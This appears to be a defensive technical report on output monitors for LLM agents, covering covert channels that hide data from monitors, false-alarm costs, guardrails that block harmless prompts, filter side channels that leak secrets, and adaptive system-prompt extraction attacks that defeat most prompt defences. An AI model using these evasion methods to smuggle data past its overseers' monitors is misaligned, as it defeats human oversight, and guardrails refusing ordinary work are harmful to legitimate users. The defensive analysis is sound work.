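A message to a permitted address can contain no recognisable secret and still carry hidden data through a covert channel, such as the spacing between words or the time between messages. A content scanner looks for known strings or patterns, so it has nothing to match. Metere's monitor is designed to reduce how much information can get through in this case, on the assumption that an attacker already controls what the agent sends.

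The first step cleans up look-alike and invisible characters. Later steps standardise spacing and repeated punctuation, replace synonyms with one standard word, and convert sentences to a standard grammatical form. An attacker cannot hide data in the choice between "big" and "large" if every message uses the same word. The monitor can also release messages on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no information.

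The monitor gives each destination an allowance of hidden bits that refills at a set rate. It estimates how much data a message could hide, deducts that from the allowance, and delays or blocks suspicious messages when the allowance runs out. If the operator set the rate at 10 bits an hour, a random 40-character key of about 238 bits would take almost a day to leak, once any initial allowance was used up. This limit depends on the estimates being right. Metere deliberately sets them high, so harmless attachments and long identifiers also use up the allowance.

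Separate steps remove fine colour differences from images and inaudible sounds from audio. Metere doubts that any classifier can reliably distinguish real music from data disguised as audible tones. The monitor therefore leaves a file unaltered only if it has a valid digital signature from a program the operator trusts.

To test the monitor, Metere wrote 15 programs that hide data and matching programs that try to recover it. The measure is the mutual information between each hidden bit X and the recovered bit Y:

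I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum covers the four combinations of hidden and recovered bits. If half of the hidden bits are ones and the receiver correctly recovers 75% of the ones and 75% of the zeros, each hidden bit conveys about 0.19 bits of information. A receiver who guesses at random is right half the time and gains no information.

With every step enforced, 14 of the 15 methods leaked no data. The remaining method hides data in an image's average brightness, which the monitor can't hold constant without making dark and light pictures look alike. Instead, the monitor rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, which limits the method to at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image.

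The default settings do much less, because at first the monitor enforces only the steps that should leave legitimate messages unharmed and logs what the other steps find. In this mode it reduced the capacity of the text channels by 60% on average. It eliminated the channels that used invisible characters, look-alike letters and the order of data fields. The channels that used spacing, punctuation, synonyms and Base64 kept their full capacity, although the monitor flagged every attempt.

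Metere's company makes the monitor, and Metere wrote the hiding programs, so the zeros apply to methods that the designer knew about. Each text result comes from only 20 trials. The benchmark did not include the strongest option, in which a language model rewrites the whole message. Hidden instructions in the message might also influence the rewriting model.

The benchmark doesn't measure how much ordinary traffic the full settings would damage, which matters more to most operators. Replacing words with synonyms could alter a contract or a quotation, and sending on a fixed schedule slows every reply. A retailer would struggle to justify these drawbacks for an agent that tracks parcels. The full monitor makes more sense for the few agents that handle very sensitive data and rarely send messages.

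### Network defaults for coding and browsing agents

Default settings matter because many operators and users never change them. Anthropic's products have different defaults, partly because they run in different places.

| Product | Where its code runs | Documented network default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's code tool | Anthropic's servers | Package managers and a few other approved domains (October 2025) |
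| Claude Code | The user's computer | No network inside the sandbox (May 2026) |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer, later the cloud | A set list of domains (January 2026) |

Claude Code, which runs on the user's own computer and can reach the most there, has the strictest default. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user must manually approve any command that matches no existing rule. That default suits programmers, who can usually read the command. Anthropic considered it unsuitable for Cowork's users, many of whom can't, and gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead. TechRadar reports that Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, which moves the risk of an escape away from the user's computer. Users who still run it locally have to tighten its settings themselves.

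A setting's name can be misleading, as with "Package managers only", so an operator should read the list of domains and check it again after updates.

A general browsing agent can't use a short allowlist, because it has to open pages nobody chose in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* attributes leaks like ShadowLeak to three conditions combined: outside text can steer the agent, the agent can read confidential data, and it can send requests anywhere. A browsing agent has to read outside text and needs wide access to the web, so the practical choice is to keep it away from confidential data. The retailer could have one agent that researches products on the open web with no access to customer records, and another that reads the records but can contact only the three delivery companies.

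## Setting thresholds and counting the cost of false alarms

Many detectors give each output a score, and the monitor acts when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more leaks but also flags more harmless replies. Leaks are so rare in ordinary traffic that even a false-positive rate of a few per cent can make a monitor unusable.

### Ten leaks in a million replies

Suppose a chatbot sends one million replies a day, ten of which leak something. The detection rates in the table come from Gakh and Bahsi, who tested Vigil, Rebuff and a third tool, LLM Guard.

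| Tool | Recall | False-positive rate | Leaks caught per day | False alarms per day | Alerts per leak caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% | 10 | 127,000 | 12,700 |
| Rebuff | 98.1% | 3.4% | 9.8 | 34,000 | 3,500 |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0 in 1,000 samples | 8.4 | 0 to 3,000 | Up to 360 |

Rebuff would catch about ten leaks and raise about 34,000 false alarms. If a reviewer needs two minutes per alert, reading them all would take more than 140 people working eight-hour days.

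Vigil raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, but a test of that size cannot show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* harmless samples is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 samples the bound is 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms a day in a million harmless replies. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, an operator would need about 300,000 harmless replies with no false alarms.

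These rates are only a rough guide to how an output monitor would perform. They include results from input checks, since most of the scanners in these tools read the user's message. Rebuff's figures also assume two repairs that Gakh and Bahsi proposed.

The general formula for precision is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of outputs that leak, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-in attempts. Even with perfect recall, a detector needed a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting recall to 70% lowered precision only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowered it to about 2%.

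A search for a known random key can easily meet Axelsson's standard, but none of the tools in the table has been shown to come close. Summary scores can hide a high rate of false alarms. Gakh and Bahsi ranked the tools by a version of the F score that heavily favours precision. LLM Guard scored 0.989 and Vigil 0.998, but on the example traffic LLM Guard would raise at least 124,000 more false alarms a day than Vigil. The scores are close because the test set had 11 attacks for every harmless prompt.

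### Choosing a threshold from costs

To choose a threshold, the operator needs rough estimates of three costs: a missed leak (L), a harmless reply that the monitor blocks (B), and a reviewer's time per alert (T). The daily cost of a threshold is then

missed leaks × L + false alarms × (B + T) + leaks caught × T

Gakh and Bahsi measured one of Vigil's scanners, a trained classifier, at two thresholds. At 0.98, it had 98.6% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Raising the threshold to 0.999 lowered recall to 96.8% and the false-positive rate to 1.4%. The table shows the daily cost for the chatbot with ten leaks in a million replies, assuming that a blocked reply costs the business 50 cents in lost goodwill and that two minutes of a reviewer's time cost $1.

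| Cost of one missed leak | No monitor | Threshold 0.999 | Threshold 0.98 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | $5,000 | $21,200 | $75,100 |
| $5,000 | $50,000 | $22,600 | $75,700 |
| $500,000 | $5,000,000 | $181,000 | $145,000 |

If a missed leak costs $500, running no monitor of this kind is cheapest. At $5,000, the higher threshold is worth using, but the lower one costs more than the leaks would. Compared with the higher threshold, the lower one catches one extra leak every five or six days and raises 36,000 extra false alarms every day, so it is the better choice only if a missed leak costs more than about $300,000.

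Nobody can estimate the cost of a leak very accurately, but a rough estimate may be enough. The choice changes only when that cost passes about $2,200, where the monitor starts to pay for itself, or $300,000. Most operators could probably tell whether a stolen password or a leaked discount cap would cost more or less than each of those amounts.

Even at the higher threshold, reading all 14,000 alerts would take nearly 60 people. If the operator instead blocked flagged replies automatically and reviewed only a small sample, each false alarm would cost little more than the 50 cents, and the monitor would pay for itself once a missed leak cost about $720. False alarms would cost even less if the operator replaced the suspected key with a placeholder instead of withholding the whole reply.

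### Different thresholds for different data

The same costs give a rule for a single reply. If *p* is the probability that the reply leaks, passing it costs pL on average, while blocking and reviewing it costs T + (1 − p)B. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > (B + T) / (L + B)

If a leaked API key would cost the retailer $100,000, the monitor should block a reply when the chance of a leak is above about 1 in 67,000. If a customer learning the discount cap would cost the retailer $50, the monitor should block a reply only when the chance is above about 3%. A single threshold for both would either let keys through or block a lot of harmless talk about discounts.

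The harm from a leak also depends on where the output goes. A customer's address does little harm in a chat with that customer but could do a lot in an email to an unknown recipient, so the retailer might set a lower threshold for emails.

The rule requires a probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one. On the example traffic, only about 1 in 5,000 prompts scoring above 0.98 on Vigil's classifier would be an attack. Rebuff has a scanner that uses a language model to rate each prompt from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o as the rater, a threshold of 0.9 caught 64% of attacks with no false alarms, while 0.752 caught 87% with a false-positive rate of 2.1%. An operator couldn't have predicted those results from the thresholds alone, and so has to label a sample of outputs at each score, ideally from the application's own traffic, and calculate what share of them were leaks.

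### Checking an alert a second time

A second check can discard many of the first one's false alarms. If it wrongly confirmed only 5% of them, Rebuff's 34,000 false alarms a day would fall to 1,700. The operator has to measure that 5% on the alerts that the first check raises, because two detectors often make the same mistakes. A second classifier that wrongly flags 5% of all replies may wrongly flag half of those that the first one wrongly flagged.

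Requiring two checks to agree can also miss real attacks. Vigil ignores an alarm from its classifier unless the prompt also resembles one in a database of known attacks. Gakh and Bahsi blame this rule for much of Vigil's lower recall, since the database recognises only the kinds of attack already in it. They built a combination that raises an alarm if the prompt matches the database, or if the classifier and a language model both flag it. It matched Rebuff's 98.1% recall and cut the false-positive rate from 3.4% to 1.6%, which would still mean 16,000 false alarms a day.

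A second stage also saves time, because the slow check runs only on replies that the first stage flags. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) puts the delay from guard models, which are language models trained to screen text, at roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds, against a typical target of under 50. If a 5-millisecond pattern search runs on every reply and a 400-millisecond model runs on the 3.4% it flags, the average delay is about 19 milliseconds. The first stage needs high recall, because the model can't catch leaks that the pattern search misses.

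Some systems divide the work by type of decision instead. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard for web applications in which fixed rules make 88% to 90% of the decisions. A language model makes the rest, mainly when checking for leaks or handling requests that no rule covers. In one test, the model caught a leak in the application's response that the rules had missed. The guard blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests, and the paper gives an upper bound of 0.22% on the false alarm rate.

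A language model can also judge a whole conversation. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), GPT-4o mini perfectly separated harmful conversations from harmless ones on the paper's benchmark. It cost about $0.0003 per session and took one to three seconds. The paper rules it out for live use because of cost, delay and privacy. Cost seems the weakest of these objections, since checking a million sessions a day would cost about $300 a day, far less than the false alarms in the worked example. An operator could avoid much of the delay by sending the model only sessions that a faster check has flagged.

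### Shadow running before enforcement

In a shadow run, the monitor checks live traffic and records what it would have blocked, but lets everything through. The NSA recommends this monitor-only mode for DLP. Live traffic often contains things that a test set leaves out. When *BACGUARD* tested its guard with an automated web browser, for example, the browser requested addresses that were missing from the synthetic data.

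When leaks are this rare, nearly all alerts are false, so the operator can estimate the number of false alarms from the number of alerts before labelling any. The operator can then set the threshold according to how many alerts the staff can review. Two reviewers who each read 30 alerts an hour for eight hours can handle 480 a day. For a chatbot that sends a million replies a day, that means a false-positive rate of at most 0.048%. By reading a random sample of the alerts, the operator can also learn which harmless text causes them, and may be able to fix a common cause without changing the threshold.

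The operator learns much less about recall from a shadow run, because it is impractical to find ten leaks by reading a million replies. To measure recall, the operator can add test conversations that leak invented secrets. Exact searches for known keys can start blocking on the first day, because they almost never raise false alarms and a key that leaks during the trial is a real loss.

Shadow running also cannot show what happens after a block. Zhang and colleagues ran AGATE, their system for checking agents' tool calls, in record-only mode on one platform and in blocking mode on another. The rewritten call that got past AGATE followed a denial on the blocking platform. People also rephrase requests after a refusal, so the number of alerts may change when the operator turns on blocking.

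### What too many alerts do to the people reading them

Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. Later studies of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, show that the problem can be large.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from the nine-person security operations centre at a US supercomputing facility. The system raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, a range that includes the hypothetical 34,000 for Rebuff. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. Despite their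 volume, the network alerts could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

In earlier research, analysts complained about too many alerts but did not consider false positives a serious problem. The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers helps to explain why. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false positives and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The interviewees attributed most false positives to benign triggers, such as a correct warning about old software that the company had decided to keep. A customer's own address is a benign trigger for an output monitor.

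Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Staff had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have distrusted the alarm. This is plausible, but the case does not prove that earlier false alarms were the reason.

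*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts cope with too many alerts by suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity and relying too much on the tool's severity scores. Suppressing a category of a monitor's alerts has the same effect as turning off that detector, but the operator may believe it is still working.

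A better response is to rank the alerts and read from the top until time runs out. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested this on eight datasets, one of which had 15,060 alerts from six rules in a week at one company. Their method raises an alert's rank if, for example, it is a rare type or if different rules fired on the same machine at about the same time. It had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity. A chatbot's operator could similarly move a conversation up the list when two different detectors flag it.

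Ranking still leaves the bad rules in place. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research that calls such methods "end of pipe" solutions, and itself argues for more precise rules. If an operator has one noisy pattern, it is usually simpler to fix the pattern.

The evidence on data loss prevention (DLP) comes mostly from industry surveys. A Cloud Security Alliance survey (2023) found that 19% of organisations named too many false positives as a top challenge, while 29% named management difficulties. *Organizations Struggle to Manage Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Alert Noise* (Thiemann, Marsh and Lundell, 2025) reports that security teams often lack the time to review their DLP alerts and the context to judge them quickly.

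The claim that users work around DLP rests on weaker evidence. In Cyberhaven's *2025 DLP Disconnect Report*, 60% of respondents said that employees were always trying to bypass their DLP. Cyberhaven also reports that 300 security leaders estimated, on average, that 51% of DLP alerts were false. Cyberhaven sells data-protection software and has an interest in making older products look bad, and the 60% figure reflects opinions about employees rather than measurements of what they did. Still, an employee whose legitimate email keeps getting blocked has an obvious reason to try a personal account, where the company's monitor cannot scan it.

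### Harmless requests that guardrails refuse

Researchers have measured false alarms in language-model systems mainly for guardrails, which are filters that block harmful content or attacks. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by Unit 42 at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, compared the guardrails of three unnamed cloud platforms at their strictest settings in early 2025.

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | Harmless replies blocked | Malicious prompts blocked, of 123 |
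| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 112 |
| 3 | 131 | 0 | 114 |

Platform 3 caught two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 and blocked 125 more harmless ones. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review code. All the harmless prompts that the other two platforms blocked were also code review requests, so a coding assistant would have a higher rate of false alarms than these averages.

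The output filters made very few mistakes, but this is weak evidence of how well a monitor for secrets would perform. The filters screened for harmful content, and the replies to harmless questions contained almost none. A monitor for keys and addresses would encounter many strings in ordinary replies that resemble them.

False-positive rates also depend on which harmless prompts the testers choose. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard rejected 1.4% of ordinary prompts and 2.2% of a set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. Two other guardrails rejected 0.2% or less of both sets combined, but *HE-Guardrail* attributes this to looser rules, which also let more attacks through. *COGNIT-Guard* reports false-positive rates of 7% to 12% for guard models on XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous.

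### Interrupted agent tasks

False alarms do more damage in an agent, because one wrong block can stop an otherwise successful task. If a monitor wrongly blocks 3.4% of steps at random, a 20-step task has a 50% chance of finishing without an interruption. Even at 0.4%, the rate Anthropic reports for its approval classifier on harmless commands, about 8% of 20-step tasks and a third of 100-step tasks would be wrongly blocked at least once.

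*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how guardrails affect agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, such as household robots. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.9% of its safe tasks. Llama Guard, in its least intrusive position, had a false-positive rate of 2.7% and reduced completion to 59.2%. EMBGuard had a false-positive rate of 26.8% and reduced completion to 45.2%. Giving EMBGuard the robot's camera image as well as text lowered its false-positive rate to 18.1% and raised completion to 50.7%, but it also let more attacks through.

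Most of the guardrails slowed the agent down, and the slowest made tasks take about 20 times as long. One version of Llama Guard appeared to speed the agent up, to 0.91 of the usual time, but it had a fairly high false-positive rate and probably ended some tasks early by blocking them.

These guardrails look for dangerous instructions. AGATE's data check is closer to an output monitor's job, and its denials in six of Zhang and colleagues' 11 harmless file-processing tasks came to eight altogether:

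- Five stopped the agent from legitimately reusing text that it had read.
- Two were mistaken matches between files with the same name in different places.
- One correctly enforced the operator's rule about where data could go.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks the agent went on to finish, so six of 11 is not a task failure rate. The sample is also too small to give a precise rate, and four other everyday tasks, tested separately, produced no false positives.

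Some false denials were easy to remove. AGATE had been searching every part of a tool call, including the agent's description of the call, which often repeats text from a file the agent has just read. The description is not sent anywhere, so Zhang and colleagues limited the search to the parts that carry data to the destination. On one platform, this cut a separate group of false denials from four to none.

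Legitimate reuse is harder to handle. An agent converting a spreadsheet has to copy data from one file to another, and a thief's agent does the same. Raising the threshold would not separate the two, because the copied text matches the original perfectly in both cases. Zhang and colleagues leave the operator to specify data from which sources may go to which destinations. For instance, the retailer could allow order records into the warehouse's folder and have AGATE block them in emails to outside addresses.

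## Responding when the monitor finds a leak

When a reply crosses the threshold, the monitor can record it, change it, stop it or hold it for a person to read. The right choice depends on the kind of data and on how much a false alarm would harm a legitimate user.

| Action | What the recipient gets | Cost of a false alarm to a legitimate user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log only | The original reply | None |
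| Redact | The reply with a placeholder such as {EMAIL} | One missing detail, possibly the one they asked for |
| Block | A stock message | The whole answer |
| Regenerate | A new reply, written without the protected text | A delay, and possibly a vague or wrong answer |
| Pause the session | Nothing more until the pause ends | The rest of the conversation |
| Ask a person | The reply, if the reviewer approves it | A wait, and a stranger reading the conversation |

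Amazon's filtering service for language models, Bedrock Guardrails, offers the first three. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* suggests blocking for a chatbot that answers general questions from public documents, since its answers should not need personal data. It suggests redaction for summaries of conversations between customers and support staff. The filter does not check what a model passes to its tools, so an agent's operator needs a separate check on tool calls. A placeholder would often be useless in a tool call anyway, because an email addressed to "{EMAIL}" would not arrive.

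Redaction also requires the monitor to hold text back. Bedrock can send a reply before it finishes scanning, but AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that redaction does not work in this mode.

### Matching the response to the data

Redacting a live credential doesn't affect most users, because few replies need a working key. The monitor should replace the whole value, since a partly hidden password is easier to guess, and alert somebody at once. If the key appears in a tool call, the monitor should block the call. A second hit in the same session is a good reason to pause the session, because the user may be trying disguises that the monitor can't recognise. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) recommends quarantining anomalous sessions and limiting accounts that send unusual numbers of queries. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises that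 containment should be reversible, which is a reason to prefer a short pause to closing a customer's account.

Redaction works badly when a reply leaks only part of the instructions. If the retailer's chatbot recites its rules and the monitor removes only the sentence about discounts, the customer can read the rest and see that something is missing. A new reply is usually better. If the leaked part only describes the chatbot's tone, logging it is enough.

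The monitor can let personal data through if it belongs to the recipient, but should redact it if it belongs to another customer. Redaction leaves the other customer's record in the context, and any later reply could leak it in a form the monitor misses, so the application should also remove the record or start a new session without it.

Human review suits outgoing emails and files better than chat, where few customers will wait. The reviewer also has to be allowed to see the data.

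### How a refusal can give information away

If the monitor refuses only when a reply involves the secret, an observer can learn about the secret from the refusals. A refusal is still a reasonable response to a request for harmful content, because the only aim there is to withhold the content.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an email-writing assistant whose system prompt set a limit of 100 words. They first used a version of PromptKeeper that returned an empty reply whenever its likelihood test detected a leak. Asking for the limit directly would mostly produce empty replies. They then had the assistant state a series of possible limits between 20 and 200. It repeated numbers far from 100 and returned nothing for numbers close to it, so the empty replies showed roughly where the limit was. Changing the detector's sensitivity did not remove the pattern.

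The assistant only repeated the tester's own guesses, so all the information came from the monitor's reaction. A placeholder can reveal information in the same way as an empty reply. If the retailer's monitor redacts only phone numbers that match a customer's record, a redaction confirms that the number belongs to a customer. The monitor can avoid this by redacting every phone number except the user's own and the shop's public ones. This produces more false alarms, but the monitor's reaction no longer depends on the customer records.

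Instructions have no fixed format, so that solution doesn't work for them. Jiang and colleagues instead aim to make the final reply look the same whether or not the first one leaked. When PromptKeeper detects a leak, it discards the reply and has the model answer the same question with a dummy prompt. The dummy has the same length and language as the real prompt but contains only general instructions. They had the model draft a system prompt for a generic chatbot, then adjusted its length by hand. With this method, the assistant repeated every number, including those near 100, and the pattern disappeared. The demonstration covered one prompt and one secret, so it shows that the problem exists and that the remedy can work, but not how often either happens.

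### What regeneration requires and costs

Regeneration works only if the detector catches the leak, since a missed leak goes out unchanged. It also needs a second call to the model, and the application has to hold the first reply until the check is complete. Jiang and colleagues describe a variant for streamed replies that tests the partial reply as the model writes, under a slightly stricter setting, and switches to the dummy prompt partway through if it detects a leak.

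The dummy prompt replaces only the system prompt. If the secret came from a retrieved document or an earlier message, the application has to remove that too, or the second reply may leak it again. A reply that took two model calls will also usually arrive later than one that took a single call, and this delay can reveal that the monitor reacted. To prevent this, an operator can delay replies so that they all take about the same time, but this makes every user wait longer.

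After a false alarm, the customer gets an answer generated without the operator's instructions. If she asked about returns, the new reply can't explain the retailer's policy, because the policy was in the discarded prompt. The model might reply that it lacks the information, or it might invent a policy. OWASP's guide describes how Air Canada's chatbot invented a rule about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. That chatbot had no such monitor, but a regenerated reply could cause the same kind of trouble.

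The operator can reduce this risk by putting the public parts of the real prompt, such as the returns policy, into the dummy. The dummy would be less generic than the one Jiang and colleagues tested, but it would contain nothing the retailer wants to hide. Jiang and colleagues also found that a more lenient detector kept replies closer to the operator's instructions but protected the prompt slightly less well.

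### Filters that reveal their own list

The problem predates PromptKeeper and can expose much more than a word limit. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied filters that stop a model from reproducing its training data, like the one in the 2022 test of verbatim matching. If such a filter blocks every run of words from the training data, any run the model does produce was not in that data. An outsider can therefore work out what the developer collected by testing many passages.

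They tried this on GitHub Copilot, using changes that programmers had made to a popular public project over several years. With the filter on, Copilot could produce all the sampled code written after October 2021, but not much of the older code. They inferred that Copilot's developers had last collected training data around then, which matched the training cutoff of other OpenAI models of the time.

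In a second experiment, the researchers added 1,000 simulated private keys to a filter for GPT-Neo but did not train the model on them, so the keys could leak only through the filter. By watching what the filter blocked, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of roughly 340,000 to 376,000 queries per key.

Limiting the number of queries would make this kind of attack much slower, but would do little to protect a word limit or a discount cap, which has few plausible values. The keys were also vulnerable because the filter reacted to runs of 20 tokens, so the researchers could confirm a key piece by piece. A monitor that reacts only to a complete random key doesn't have this weakness, because an attacker would have to guess every character correctly at once, but it would miss a partial leak.

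A monitor that compares messages from different users can leak as well. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence for image classifiers that stores all users' queries and rejects any new query that closely resembles one of them. They submitted 2,000 images and used the rejections to identify, without error, the 1,000 that simulated users had already sent. An operator might want to pool users' messages to catch an attacker with several accounts, which AdvGuard does not attempt. The operator would then have to ensure that one customer could not use the rejections to discover another's question.

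### Replacing a leaked credential

Revoking a leaked key makes every copy of it useless, but many organisations don't do this. Leon, of the security company Truffle Security, tracked 10,000 secrets that had leaked on GitHub. After 31 days, 74% still worked, and most of the revocations had happened in the first three days. The study is titled *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, but a month of data can't show that. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of the valid secrets it found in 2022 still worked four years later, and attributes this to the fear of breaking live systems.

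Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* looked at what developers did instead. The company found more than 22,000 working secrets on two code-hosting sites, GitLab and Bitbucket, and reported them to users and partners. Six months later, 80.9% still worked and 63.7% of the developers had not tried to fix the problem. In 33% of the repositories with live secrets, a developer had overwritten the file, which left the key active and visible in the project's history. The retailer would make an equivalent mistake if it deleted the key from the system prompt without revoking it.

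Both companies sell tools for finding secrets, and some of the keys probably belonged to abandoned projects. An operator whose monitor has just identified the leaked key ought to do better, but may have to act quickly. When Truffle Security published decoy keys on GitHub, it recorded 43 uses in the first hour. A key leaked in a private chat is harder to find than one on a public website, but the user may have asked for it deliberately.

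Advice differs on what to do first. GitHub tells security teams to assume that a warning is real if they can't quickly rule it out, and to revoke exposed credentials immediately. GitGuardian recommends first finding out what the key unlocks, checking for unauthorised use and working out what will break. The better order depends on whether the reply went out. If a customer has received the key, the retailer should revoke it at once and accept that order lookups will fail until a new one is in place. If the monitor stopped the reply, the retailer has time to create a new key, switch the application over and then revoke the old one.

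The retailer should replace the key even in the second case. GitHub recommends replacing any credential that may have been exposed, and a user who got the model to write the key once may already have obtained it in a form the monitor missed. The retailer can work much faster in either order if it has already listed what each key is for.

Software can also revoke leaked keys automatically. In Truffle Security's demonstration, an automated process disabled a GitHub token 12 seconds after someone published it. Automatic revocation suits exact matches with known keys. If the monitor matched only a general pattern, the operator would need to confirm the match first, because a harmless string could otherwise cause an outage.

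### Finding other copies and fixing the cause

The reply that raised the alarm may not have been the first to leak. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, tells organisations to look for signs of an incident beyond the known targets and warns that a superficial search can let the incident continue unnoticed. The retailer should therefore search earlier replies, emails, tool calls and files for the same key, both in plain text and in its encoded forms, going back to the day the key entered the context. The order system's records may also show whether anyone used the key from an unfamiliar machine.

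To trace a reworded secret, such as the discount cap, the retailer could have a language model reread the conversations that mention discounts. This is slow, but nobody is waiting for a reply.

NIST says that organisations should notify affected people, and where necessary regulators, as laws and contracts require. GitHub recommends involving legal and privacy staff early if sensitive data is at risk. Notification is particularly important for personal data because the operator can't revoke it. A customer can't change a leaked diagnosis the way she can change a password, and she can only take precautions if someone tells her what leaked and who received it.

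The operator also has to fix whatever gave the model access to the secret. That could mean moving the key out of the prompt, or having the retrieval step check who is logged in. Adding a rule to the monitor doesn't replace either fix. NIST advises fixing the root cause before returning a system to use. Secrets can also return after they are removed. In Truffle Security's study, 5.9% of repositories had a secret added back after someone had removed one. The retailer can watch for this by leaving the revoked key on the monitor's list. The key is now harmless, but if it appears in a reply, the model must be able to read another copy somewhere.

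### Keeping secrets out of the monitor's logs

Investigators need records of what the model sent, but those records can put all the secrets the monitor caught in one place. Redacting a reply does not necessarily redact the log. AWS warns that Bedrock's invocation logs, if switched on, always contain the original request, whatever the filter did. The filter's report to the application also includes the original value of each match, so an application that saves the report also saves the secret.

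A safer record of each alert contains:

- the time, the session and the destination of the output
- the name of the secret or the type of data, without its value
- the rule that matched and the action the monitor took
- a keyed hash of the matched value

An investigator can use the hash to find other alerts for the same value without reading it. The operator should store the hashing key separately, as for the monitor's list of secrets. Alert messages need the same care as the log. GitGuardian attributes about 28% of incidents to leaks in collaboration and productivity tools, so an alert that includes the leaked secret may cause another incident when it is posted in the security team's chat.

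Sometimes the investigator has to read the reply, if only to check whether the alarm was false. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends recording who asked, which sources the model used and what it returned, and protecting the logs so that they don't become a new leak. The operator can keep full transcripts in a separate encrypted store, open only to named staff, and record each time someone reads one. Redacting the transcripts before storage helps, but any secret that the monitor missed will still be there, so it is worth rerunning a detector over the store after improving it.

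If the retailer deletes transcripts after 30 days, a thief who breaks into the transcript store gets at most a month of conversations, but nobody can check whether a key leaked two months ago. The retailer could keep transcripts longer for agents that handle credentials and delete ordinary customer chats sooner. Any extracts or screenshots that investigators save as evidence need the same protection as the transcript store. Unlike copies of a revoked key, which are harmless, copies of a customer's medical details remain sensitive until someone deletes them.

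## Testing a monitor against an attacker who adapts

A monitor that stops every attack on a published list may still fail in use, because an attacker who is blocked tries something else. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Two of them add text to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. A standard set of attacks got past these two as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that learned from each response succeeded more than 95% of the time.

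The most encouraging result for output monitors against an attacker who adapts comes from Deep and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Swept AI, a company that tests AI systems.

### Nine defences and up to 500 rounds

Deep and colleagues wrote a system prompt containing three secrets (a login token, a database ID and an escalation code), five ordinary instructions and a name for the bot. The automated attacker did not know the secrets. In the main tests, the attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off, so that the results would depend on the added defences.

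The attacker made ten attempts per round. A scoring program searched each reply for exact matches and gave 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the bot's name and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words from the prompt. Any score above zero counted as a leak. The attacker then revised its best attempts and also tried approaches it had rarely used.

In a first test of 25 rounds, the undefended chatbot disclosed its whole prompt. It leaked nothing when protected by the output filter or the full combination of defences, and a little under the other defences, with top scores between 0.05 and 0.7. Deep and colleagues then continued each test until a reply scored at least 0.9 or the attacker had completed 500 rounds.

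| Defence | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The chatbot has no added protection | Broke in round 9 |
| Input screening | Fixed patterns and a language model check the user's message | Broke in round 39 |
| Security rules | The prompt forbids revealing credentials | Broke in round 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's message as data | Broke in round 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy | The prompt gives itself priority over the user | Broke in round 247 |
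| Sandwich | Security rules open and close the prompt | Broke in round 277 |
| Output filter | Ordinary code blocks replies that contain pieces of the prompt | No leaks in 500 rounds |
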